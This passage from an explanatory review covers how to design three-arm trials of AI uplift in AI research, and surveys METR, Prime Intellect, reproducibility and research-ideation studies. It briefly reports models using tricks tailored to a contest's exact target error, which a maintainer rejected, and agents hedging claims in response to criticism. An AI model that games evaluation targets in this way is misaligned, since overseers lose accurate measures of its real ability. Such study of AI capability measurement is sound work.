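METR gave its developers a live training session and checked that each could get Cursor to edit files, accept the changes and undo them. It saw no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with the tool. For an AI research trial, half a day of practice on tasks from outside the trial seems a sensible minimum. The human-only arm should get equal time with the code, because otherwise the human-AI arm will also have a head start on it.

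Both arms should use the same editor, with the AI switched off in one. Otherwise, the trial also measures the effect of an unfamiliar editor. METR checked for this in its first trial and found that developers who used similar editors in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI.

Participants will always know whether they have an AI, so their expectations may affect the result. Several developers in METR's study said they sometimes used AI when it wasn't helping because they were in the study. Researchers can tell participants to use the AI only as much as they find useful, but this probably won't remove the effect completely.

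### Choosing what to randomise

An organiser can assign people to arms, assign each person's tasks to arms, or combine the two.

If each person stays in one arm, nobody has to switch between ways of working, but differences in skill between people add a lot of noise. Chance can also put more of the skilled people in one arm. If 10 of 40 engineers are senior, randomly dividing the 40 into two equal arms will put at least seven of the senior engineers in the same arm 27% of the time. To prevent this, the guidelines recommend measuring expertise and AI skill first, then randomising separately within each level in small blocks, so that five senior engineers go to each arm. Organisers should also record the software and random seed they used, and keep the next assignment hidden from whoever enrols participants.

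METR randomised tasks rather than developers, so each developer worked both with and without AI and served as their own comparison. No task appeared twice, because each came from the developer's own list. When organisers set the tasks, they have to prevent repeats, since an engineer who has already sped up a script will do it much faster the second time. One solution is to use two scripts. Half of the engineers speed up script A without AI and script B with an agent, and the other half do the reverse. Within each half, some start with the AI and others without it, so that practice and tiredness affect both arms equally.

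People can still carry general tricks from one task to another. An engineer who watches the agent load data in parallel on script B may do the same when working on script A without AI an hour later. The human-only result then includes some help from the AI, which shrinks the measured uplift. If the tasks share many tricks, it is safer to keep each person in one arm and recruit a larger sample.

Agents can attempt the same task any number of times, provided each run starts with no memory or files from earlier ones. The AI-only runs should use the same model version as the human-AI arm, in the same weeks.

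Participants can also share what they learn with people in other arms, or use AI when they aren't supposed to. Anybody with a browser can get a chatbot, whereas people in the control group of a drug trial can rarely get the drug. The practitioners in the interviews suggested lending people restricted laptops, monitoring their use, scheduling the arms at different times, and letting people admit at the end that they broke the rules without losing their pay. If colleagues are bound to swap tips, organisers can assign each team to a single arm, although they then need many more people.

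### How many attempts a trial needs

The invented trial used earlier to define the differences between arms had a human contribution of 0.06 over all its tasks. To detect a difference δ between two arms of equal size, when scores have standard deviation σ, each arm needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

attempts. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real one at 80%. If δ is 0.06 and σ is 0.20, n is about 175. The difference is 0.3 standard deviations, within the range of 0.3 to 0.4 that the guidelines suggest planning for when nobody knows how large the effect will be.

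At eight hours per attempt and $150 an hour, 175 attempts cost $210,000 in wages. A human-only arm of the same size costs another $210,000. The table shows how the design changes the cost of the human-AI arm.

| Design | Human-AI attempts | AI-only attempts | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal arms | 175 | 175 | $210,000 |
| Four AI-only attempts for each human-AI attempt | 109 | 436 | $130,800 |
| Equal arms, compared within each task | 88 | 88 | $105,600 |
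| Equal arms, false-alarm rate of 0.5% | 296 | 296 | $355,200 |

Extra AI-only attempts help because they cost no wages, but even with an unlimited number of them, the organiser would need about 88 human-AI attempts because the noise in the people's scores remains. The third row assumes that half of the variation in scores comes from differences in task difficulty, which comparing the arms on the same task removes.

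Testing participants before the trial saves money in a similar way. If the test predicts their trial scores as well as METR's developers predicted their times, with a correlation of about 0.6, adjusting for test results removes 36% (0.6²) of the variance. The number of attempts needed in the first row then falls from 175 to about 112. The test takes each participant an hour and is probably the cheapest improvement available.

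The last row uses the threshold of 0.005 that the guidelines recommend for new claims about AI's effects, because early studies in a young field set expectations for later ones. This stricter threshold makes the trial 1.7 times as large. It is easiest to justify for a one-off result that will decide a policy. For a trial repeated every year, spending the extra money on the next repeat seems wiser, and the guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications.

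Comparing the human contribution between two kinds of task takes even more data. Detecting a difference of 0.06 between, say, safety and capabilities tasks takes about 700 attempts per arm, four times as many as before. Larger differences need far fewer attempts. In the invented trial, the human contribution was −0.04 on well-defined tasks and +0.16 on ambiguous ones, and 63 attempts per arm would be enough to detect that difference of 0.20.

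### Why repeated attempts are not independent

All these numbers hold only if each attempt provides new information. Thirty-five engineers making five attempts each gives 175 attempts, but an engineer who is good at finding slow code will do well on all five, so those five partly repeat the same information.

When each person stays in one arm, statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between two attempts by the same person. With five attempts and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so the 175 attempts give as much information as about 97 independent ones. To match 175 independent attempts, the organiser needs 315 attempts by 63 engineers, at a cost of $378,000.

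If each person does some tasks with AI and some without, differences in general skill cancel out of the comparison. But AI may still help some people more than others, and researchers can't learn how much the benefit varies among people outside the trial by giving each participant more tasks. This is one reason to be cautious about METR's 2025 result, which comes from 246 tasks but only 16 developers.

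Repeated attempts on the same task also provide overlapping information. An organiser could run an agent on the fine-tuning script 400 times and learn precisely how well it does on that script, but almost nothing about how it does on other research tasks. Suppose the true human contribution varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.15. The average over ten tasks then has a standard error of at least 0.15/√10, or about 0.047, however many times each task is attempted. An average contribution of 0.06 would be hard to tell from zero. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 50 tasks, even with unlimited attempts at each.

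When money is tight, adding people and tasks is usually better than adding attempts. Analysts should also use a model that allows scores to vary by person and by task, because an ordinary test that treats all attempts as independent will give a confidence interval that is too narrow.

### Registering the plan and analysing the data

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should name the main outcome, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, the rules for excluding people, and the analysis. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the biology trial's paper, reports that the organisers registered their statistical plan before they learned which participants had been using AI. Independent judges decided who had succeeded.

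An analysis plan is especially useful in a trial with three arms, because there are three pairs to compare. If an analyst tests every pair at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is about 12%. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids this problem. For questions about automation, the natural choice is the human contribution, which is the difference between the human-AI arm and the AI arm, because it shows whether people still improve on the AI. A claim of synergy needs two tests, because the human-AI arm has to outperform both of the others.

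Organisers can also register predictions in advance, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious. Most of the experts and forecasters whose predictions were recorded expected AI to help the biology novices more than it did.

The main analysis should keep everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did (intention-to-treat). In METR's first trial, recordings showed that developers didn't use AI on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. Removing those tasks would bias the result, because developers may have skipped the AI on the tasks they knew best. If permission to use AI raises the average score by 0.05 and people use it on 84% of tasks, the effect of actually using it is about 0.05/0.84 = 0.06. This calculation assumes that permission has no effect on scores when people don't use the AI, and it belongs in the report as a secondary result.

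The guidelines recommend describing the strength of evidence instead of calling it significant or not. The confidence interval for the slowdown METR reported in 2025 implies a p-value of about 0.03. If AI made no difference, a result at least this far from zero would come up about 3% of the time. That meets the usual 5% threshold but not the guidelines' 0.5% threshold, so the result would probably count as suggestive under the guidelines.

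They also offer a template for stating a finding in one sentence, with the people, tasks, comparison, period and limits. A claim such as "AI slows programmers down" omits nearly all of these details. Applied to METR's trial, the template gives something like "For 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects, permission to use early-2025 AI tools increased task time by 19% (2% to 39%), compared with using no generative AI."

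Nobody has tested whether trials that follow the 33 guidelines turn out better. The paper acknowledges this and says the full set may be too demanding for some teams. Most of the individual rules have a long record in medicine and economics, so it is mainly the parts adapted to AI that are in doubt.

### Models that go out of date

The biology trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and it cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, many users had already replaced the models tested in the trial.

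Faster trials would help, but recruitment, ethics approval and eight weeks of laboratory work can only be shortened so much. The METR post therefore proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check cheaper benchmarks, which can test each new model between trials. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model to one already running is fairly easy. The organiser who wrote the post considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than funding.

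A model can also change during a trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If all arms switch to the new version at the same time, the comparison between them is still fair, but the results cover more than one version of the model. But if the human-AI arm runs in March and the AI-only arm in May, an update between the two may cause the difference in their results. Organisers should ask the developer to keep one version available for the whole trial, and record which version each attempt used.

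Comparisons across years are harder still, because people, tools and habits change along with the models. A rise in the human-AI score from 0.60 one year to 0.75 the next could come from a better model or from engineers who have learned to direct agents. Testing last year's model with this year's engineers would help separate the two. If they score 0.66 with it, 0.09 of the rise comes from the new model and 0.06 from everything else. This works only if the developer still offers the old model and the tasks have stayed private.

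When tasks are repeated from one year to the next, new engineers should do them, since last year's participants have already seen them. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests two or three engineers per task, which would reduce the effect of any one person's skill. With so few, a small change in results between years could still be due to different engineers taking part.

### Results that nobody publishes

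The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed discussed 16 studies and expected that three would never be published, for commercial or security reasons. Published results can also be hard to use. One practitioner complained that companies often don't state, in the documents they release with their models, whether participants had a day or a week for a task.

The result a company would prefer depends on the trial. A company selling a coding agent would like to report a large uplift, while a company that wants to show its model is safe to release would like to report a small uplift in biology.

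Selective publication can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and a company runs five trials with 175 attempts per arm. If people contribute nothing in any of them and the company publishes only the highest result, that result will on average show a human contribution of about 0.025. Selective publication also exaggerates real effects when trials are small. With 30 attempts per arm, a difference has to reach about 0.10 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference is 0.06 and only significant positive results are published, every published estimate will be at least 1.7 times the true difference.

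Preregistration lets outsiders notice when a trial's results haven't been published, but it can't make a company release them. A contract that gives independent researchers the right to publish is a stronger safeguard, although researchers who depend on a company for access may not be able to negotiate one. Under the guidelines, reports should also state who controlled the design and publication, and disclose any support from the company whose product is being tested, including free use of its models.

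For its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR agreed that the company could remove non-public information, but kept the right to say whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Readers could therefore learn how much Anthropic had removed, and a table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. A similar clause in the contract for a three-arm trial could let the organisers name every arm, task category and outcome that a company withheld, so that readers would at least know if AI-only results existed.

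## Results on engineering tasks with an automatic score

A program can time a training script in minutes, without paying an expert, so most experiments on AI research use automatically scored engineering tasks. None of the recent ones tested all three arms (humans alone, AI alone and human-AI teams). Each used a substitute for what was missing, such as comparing against an older model instead of no AI, or against a public record instead of a human-only arm.

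### METR's pilot with a fixed task

The fine-tuning pilot that METR published on 30 November 2026 randomly assigned people to either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group had reached after eight active hours. From these times, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud calculated a 1.8-fold speed-up.

The pilot compares T₂ with T₁, so it can't show how much the engineers added to either model. They may have added little, given how well Opus 4.6 does alone on RE-Bench, which includes a version of this task. But passing a threshold on RE-Bench doesn't show how much further an engineer could improve the script.

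The ratio also depends on how the Opus 4.6 group spent its last hours. Suppose that group had cut the running time to 60 minutes after five hours and then made no further progress. The Fable 5 group reached 60 minutes after 4.4 hours, so its real lead would be 36 minutes of work, or a factor of 1.14, but dividing the full eight hours by 4.4 would still give 1.8. The method can also understate the speed-up, because it ignores any progress the Fable 5 group made in its remaining 3.6 hours, which may have led to a running time that Opus 4.6 users would never have reached.

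METR presents the experiment as a test of the method. It published the work as a research note, a format for unpolished updates that get less review than its research posts and may not reflect the organisation's view. The figure covers one script and one pair of models. It is a saving in researchers' active hours, not necessarily in days or money.

### The price of human progress in the NanoGPT speedrun

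The NanoGPT speedrun has drawn far more human work than a trial could pay for. Contestants train a small language model on a fixed collection of web text until its prediction error on unseen text falls to 3.28, and can change almost anything about the training method. The fastest run on eight H100 processors sets the record. From May 2024 to April 2026, 38 contributors cut the time over 82 records from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

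METR (2026) explained in an April note that such contests are useful for judging agents because the work resembles real AI research and the long history of contributions gives a rough idea of how much human effort progress takes. Some results have also spread beyond the contest, such as the Muon optimiser, an algorithm that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Contestants first developed it for NanoGPT, and it is now widely used. However, the contest model is tiny compared with commercial ones, so a trick that works on it may fail on larger models.

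For its July note on expenditure horizons, METR estimated how much people's progress costs. In interviews, two prolific contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together improved the running time by 9.8%, or between 14 and 15 hours per 1%. METR also had Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind the records from the code changes and discussions. The model's average was 10 hours per 1%, but it had underestimated the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

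The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because the multiplier comes from the same six records. METR's 95% interval for the multiplier runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the cost of a 1% improvement between about $1,600 and $3,900. That range still leaves out some work. One contributor spent about 500 hours in a year thinking and chatting about ideas, or 28 hours for each of 18 records, while the average record in the interviews took 24 hours of direct work. Several records also borrowed from published papers, and the estimate doesn't count the hours spent on those papers.

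Nor is the contest a clean human-only arm. An AI produced record 72, and other contributors have had AI help.

### What six AI models achieved with $10,000

METR gave six models one run each, starting from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each model could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and computing over five days. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no improvement that remained after re-running. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. A model's expenditure horizon is the budget above which people would have achieved more than the model for the same money.

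Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 achieved the best results, with improvements of about 1.5% and about 1%. METR estimates that people would have charged about $3,750 for the 1.5% improvement. It expects that a more efficient scaffold would lower the agents' costs, but doubts that it would raise the maximum improvement.

METR also calculated the two horizons with cheaper and dearer human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
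|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A horizon of $120 is worth less than an hour of an engineer's time, and one of $14,400 is worth nearly 100 hours, so the same agent can look negligible or quite useful on this metric. The ranking of the two models also reverses in the first row. Since the interviews don't establish the human cost to within a factor of two, the improvements themselves, 1.5% and 1%, seem safer to rely on.

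Some of those improvements were less valuable than the measured times implied. METR showed the main changes to the contest's maintainer, who would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas. In one of the good ones, GPT-5.5 found from its own training logs that loading the data was slow, and rewrote that part. In another, Opus 4.8 gave the last stage of training a larger share of the steps, which cut about 60 steps. The maintainer rejected tricks tailored to the exact target error, such as freezing part of the model once its error was within about 0.001 of the target. Most of the other changes were "fiddling with knobs", which was acceptable but of little use for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of the same few settings.

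The acceptable changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, or improvements of about 0.9% and 0.5%. People could produce the same improvements for $2,250 and $1,250, so the horizons are at most those amounts if only acceptable work counts.

METR chose a recent starting point because earlier runs had shown contamination. Given a record from November 2024 to improve on, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one from a later record. No model showed knowledge of the records after number 78. METR couldn't rule out that developers had trained their models on the contest itself, which would distort the results and which questioning a model may not reveal. On the other hand, agents had already contributed to record 78 and may have used up some of the improvements that agents find easily.

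The study compares AI-only runs with an estimate of human-only work, so it gives a rough estimate of A − H, the difference between AI-only and human-only performance, at each budget. METR did not randomise anything and had no human-AI arm. METR notes that agents with little success alone could still speed people up a great deal. Each model had only one run, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 1.5% and 1% was luck.

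### Prime Intellect's 153 runs

Prime Intellect, an AI company, used idle processors to run more attempts on a different version of the contest. Contestants try to reduce the number of training steps needed to reach an error of 3.28, and can change only the optimiser and a few related settings. Running time doesn't affect the score, so nobody can gain by tampering with a timer.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers 153 runs by 18 models, each on a machine with eight H200 processors. The agents had no internet access and no human help. They started from a tuned solution that takes 3,290 steps and knew only that a better one existed. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times with random starting values it couldn't choose, and the average error had to fall below the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand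 tries.

The human record for comparison was 2,600 steps. The table gives six of the models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Agent time | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
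| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

Fable 5 ran for three times as long as Opus 5, so the last column reflects running time as well as ability. After 24 hours the two were 35 steps apart, but two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps at that point, so their order could be luck. The gap of 224 steps between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is probably too large to be luck. Prime Intellect reports that Fable 5 and Opus 5 lead whether the budget is measured in time, experiments or tokens.

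These results also come from selected runs. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after a day, and continued only the most promising. If scores follow a bell curve and two runs differ by 54 steps on average, the best of three will be about 40 steps ahead of a typical run. A trial organiser would have to add those steps back to estimate the average performance of an AI-only arm, and include the abandoned runs to estimate its cost.

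The human record is less certain than the agents' results because it was claimed in a pull request, a proposed change that the contest hadn't yet accepted. Prime Intellect also used a stricter test than the contest. The starting solution needed 3,290 steps to pass it, compared with the 3,250 the contest had accepted. If the record also needed 40 more steps under the stricter test, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap. Nobody has estimated how many hours of work went into the record, so the comparison can't show whether Fable 5 cost more or less than people did.

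Internet access may matter as much as the choice of model. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a May experiment in which Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating a human baseline of 2,990. Its successor, Opus 4.8, reached only 3,018 in August. But the May agents had closely followed other contestants' published changes, which the August agents couldn't see. The May experiment was also large, with two agents sharing about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 processor hours.

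### Good experimenters with few new ideas

Almost all the models in the August runs found similar ideas, and the stronger ones ran better experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run or mistook the effects of their own bugs for flaws in the idea. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, removed parts that no longer helped, and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the method had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried combining two changes that had each made results worse alone, and some of these combinations improved results.

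The instructions in effect included a small test of research judgement, because they gave the agents a slightly too large estimate of the random variation between runs. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the variation itself, and those attempts were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42, the agent also discovered that repeating an identical run gives a slightly different error, because the processors' arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. That variation is much smaller, so an agent that knows about it can detect finer differences between two methods by running both from the same random start, without extra computation.

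Scored tasks can test more than coding. Within a single long task, agents also had to design experiments and interpret noisy results, and they varied widely in how well they did both, although they did not choose the problem themselves.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect is unsure whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the contest, where small adjustments bring quick gains. In a few trial runs, a tool for searching papers made the models slightly less creative, if anything. The company also cites a related test, Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents with about 2.7 days on one machine recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

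Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% in METR's study and the number of steps by 8.3% (from 3,290 to 3,018) in Prime Intellect's. These results use different units, and the agents also had different starting points. METR started its agents from the work of 78 previous records, while Prime Intellect started them well behind the best known solution, with many published ideas still to apply. Progress at that earlier stage is also cheaper for people. METR estimates that a 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour early in the original contest, when contributors mostly imported known techniques, and more than ten times as much later. Organisers should therefore start agents at the frontier to test whether they can push research forward. Starting further back mainly tests how well agents rediscover and combine known techniques, which is useful in a laboratory but easier.

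### Newer models, and fewer human scores to compare them with

METR's July runs predate the strongest current models. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a more constrained version of the contest. Claude Mythos 5.2 did well enough on the same task to help persuade METR (2026) that it was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results can be checked. METR also based this judgement partly on information from Anthropic. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought this unlikely.

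These tests covered only AI systems working alone, without random assignment. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR approved the final text. The judgement on Mythos 5.2 compares one AI with another, so it is evidence that A has risen. It is still unknown how far A is above or below H on the contest, or whether an engineer would improve on Mythos 5.2. METR concluded in July that agents working alone had hardly affected progress on NanoGPT, but that conclusion applies to the models it tested then.

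The capability update of 20 November by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models and abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. It finds that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. It too is an evaluation of AI systems rather than a trial with people, but Kinniment and colleagues still have to judge how difficult each task is for a person. An appendix covers estimating difficulty and collecting human baselines.

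Human baselines have become harder to collect. Becker and colleagues found that more and more developers refuse to work without AI. Tasks that challenge current models also take people longer. At $150 an hour, three attempts at each of 50 forty-hour tasks would cost $900,000. Some people will also fail, leaving the organiser without a completion time for the hardest tasks, where a human score would be most informative.

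To calculate its time horizons, METR took a task's length to be the average time of the people who succeeded, or a rough estimate where nobody did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that this average ignores failed attempts and is treated as exact even when it comes from a few people. Counting failures makes the tasks look harder for people and raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 20 hours could really be about 9 or 46 hours.

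The estimated pace of improvement is much more robust. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out when the models are compared with one another. Errors may not cancel if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data. Rough human baselines can therefore be good enough to track how fast AI is improving but too rough to estimate A − H, the comparison with people that a three-arm trial is supposed to provide.

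An AI could estimate how long a task would take people, which avoids the recruitment problem, but METR's attempt at this for NanoGPT had discouraging results. Opus 4.6 underestimated the total time for the six records by about 37%, and its estimates correlated only weakly with the contributors' own. One contributor spent about 40 hours reading and experimenting before submitting a short change, which the model estimated at about seven hours' work. The contributors said that failed attempts took up most of their time, and these leave little trace in the finished code. The contributors may also have misremembered their hours, so it would be better to test the AI's estimates on tasks where somebody had kept a log.

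| Study | Arms | Random assignment | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's fixed-task pilot, November 2026 | Two human-AI arms with different models | Yes, people to models | T₂ against T₁, as a ratio of times |
| METR's NanoGPT runs, July 2026 | AI-only, with human costs estimated from past records | No | A − H at each budget, roughly |
| Prime Intellect's runs, August 2026 | AI-only, with a public record as the human score | No | Differences between models, and A against the best known human result |
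| METR's capability update, November 2026 | AI-only tests of public models | No | A, and how fast it is rising |

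## Results on reproducing studies, proposing ideas and running whole projects

Research also includes work that no program can score in a few minutes, such as checking someone else's result, choosing an idea or taking a project from a question to a finished paper. Some experiments on such work are closer to the three-arm design than the engineering contests are, but their results differ more on how people and AI compare.

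### Three kinds of team check published articles

The closest study to a full three-arm trial comes from social science. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The teams tried to reproduce the numerical results of published articles and looked for errors in them. Human-only teams worked without AI, AI-assisted teams worked with it, and AI-led teams had to get an AI to do the checks with as little guidance as possible.

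In the version of the study that Brodeur and colleagues published in 2026 as *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, AI-led teams succeeded in 37% of their reproductions. Human-only teams succeeded in about 94%, which was 57 percentage points higher, and AI-assisted teams did about as well as human-only teams. Human-only teams also found the most major errors, 0.7 more per team than AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams. The uplift from AI assistance was therefore about zero for reproduction and negative for finding errors.

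The zero difference in success rates is weak evidence because AI assistance could have raised a 94% rate by at most 6 points, too little to detect with about 34 teams per arm. The number of errors a team could find had no such limit, so the result on errors deserves more attention.

Researchers still guided the AI in the AI-led arm, although the 2026 version calls its 37% an "autonomous reproduction rate". If their guidance helped, the AI would have done worse alone. But it might have done better with a good scaffold than with people who were trying not to interfere.

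The first version of the paper dates from January 2025, so the models it tested are from 2024 or earlier. Brodeur and colleagues write in 2026 that expert judgement "currently remains indispensable" for this work, but their evidence comes from models that few researchers would now choose. The paper's field also isn't AI research, although both fields involve rerunning analyses and checking them for mistakes.

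### Reproducing papers with a coding agent

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested similar work with a much better model. Five evaluators tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each evaluator attempted ten papers, five with an agent and five without, in a random order and with a limit of three hours per paper. This made 50 sessions in all, with two or three evaluators attempting each paper. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the Codex scaffold. In sessions without the agent, evaluators could search the web but not use generative AI.

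Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent (95% interval roughly 1.6 to 2.7, calculated from the reported standard error). The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the time limit without a result and none of the sessions with the agent did. The saving in active working time could be larger still, because people may have spent much of their sessions waiting for the agent.

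All five evaluators co-wrote the paper, so they knew what it was testing. The study measured how quickly people got results, but it can't show whether those results were correct because the evaluators had no verified answers to check them against.

The same paper reports how well agents do alone on CORE-Bench v1.1, a benchmark that requires them to get a paper's code running and answer questions about its output. GPT-5.4, with the same scaffold and reasoning level as in the trial, solved 38 of 39 tasks. The benchmark's papers were easier to reproduce than the trial's because it includes only papers whose code is known to work. The trial included two social science papers that earlier checkers had failed to reproduce perfectly.

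The trial had no AI-only arm on its 20 papers, but the session reports allow a rough estimate of how the agent would have done alone. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, people did nothing beyond starting it, so it would presumably have finished those alone. If it would have failed all of the other six, people raised the completion rate by 24 percentage points, from 76% to 100%. If it would have finished some or all of them, people raised the rate by less, possibly by nothing.

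The help in those six sessions ranged from a small suggestion to complete redirection. Once, the agent spent a long time on a wrong approach before stopping, as its instructions required. It then proposed another approach, which worked after the evaluator approved it. Without the collaboration rule to stop and ask after two or three failed attempts, agents might have needed more help or less.

Nadgir and colleagues also compared how people and the agent dealt with obstacles such as missing files and broken software. In 39 cases, both met the same kind of obstacle in the same paper. The agent recovered more fully in 11 of these and the person in six, and they did equally well in 22.

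This study's result differs from that of the social science trial, in which AI assistance brought no measurable advantage. Better models explain much of the difference. The AI in the social science trial needed guidance and still failed most of the time, so it couldn't have saved anyone many hours. The trials also measured different things. Brodeur and colleagues counted errors in the articles, and Nadgir and colleagues timed the work. People who finish in half the time because an agent ran the code may still overlook more errors than people who read the code themselves. Nobody has repeated the error count with a current agent.

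Changing the scaffold can matter as much as adding a person. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the benchmark tasks in Codex but only 51% in the benchmark's own scaffold, both at medium reasoning. It could solve every task in at least one of the three scaffolds that Nadgir and colleagues tried. Trial organisers who compare a human-AI team with an agent in a poor scaffold could therefore credit people with fixing problems that a better scaffold would have prevented.

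### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known comparison of new research ideas from humans and AI, but it is now dated because its AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote or reviewed proposals for the study. The reviewers scored 49 ideas from each of three sources without knowing the source. Experts wrote the first set, an AI generated and ranked the second, and one author picked the third by hand from the AI's ideas.

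The experts' ideas averaged 4.84 out of 10 for novelty, the AI's ideas 5.64, and the AI ideas hand-picked by a person 5.81. The AI's lead over the experts was statistically significant, though reviewers rated its ideas slightly less feasible. The hand-picked set could count as a human-AI arm, but the person could only choose among finished proposals, which raised the average novelty score by just 0.17 points.

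The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Most came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they ranked it only slightly above the middle of their past ideas. The AI, by contrast, had produced 4,000 ideas on each topic. About 95% were near-duplicates, but that still left around 200 to rank.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 experts to carry out ideas from the first study, some written by people and some by the AI. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on one idea and wrote a four-page paper about it, which other researchers reviewed blind. People did the work in both groups, so the study compared only the ideas.

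Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures (novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall score). This closed the gap from the first study, and on many measures the experts' ideas now scored higher. Because there were only 43 projects, the larger drop in the AI's scores is better established than the experts' lead.

Executing the ideas changed the ranking because reviewers could judge results instead of guessing whether a method would work. An unusual idea that sounds plausible gets the benefit of the doubt in a proposal, but a finished paper can show that the method barely beat the standard one or cost far more to run.

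Selection probably made the scores of the AI's ideas fall more steeply. Those ideas were chosen from hundreds of proposals by how promising they looked, so more of their advantage may have been in their appearance. If half of the differences in how good proposals look reflect how well they would work, an idea that looks two points better than average should turn out only one point better when tried. Ratings of proposals alone therefore aren't enough to tell which arm of a three-arm trial has the better ideas. However, carrying out 43 ideas, at 100 hours each and $150 an hour, would cost $645,000 in wages.

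### Agents that get only a research question

By 2026, experimenters could also ask an agent to carry out the idea. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a "shadow evaluation", in which an agent worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and some of that paper's authors graded the result. The agent couldn't have memorised the answer or found it online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

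The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table has drifted from the data a model was built for. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, and graphics processors for experiments, and it could have other AI systems review its drafts.

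This arm was nearly AI-only. The experimenters fixed a fault in the scaffold, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite. They didn't suggest any research directions, but the extra day and the rewrite may have improved the papers a little.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), they gave the paper on personas a 2 and the one on data drift a 1. They also found good things in the work, including the literature searches, a few minor findings and initial hypotheses similar to their own early ones. From the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five ways in which the projects went wrong after that start:

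- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data and treated the failures as substantive negative findings.
- They responded to criticism without much creativity, by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed a better experiment.
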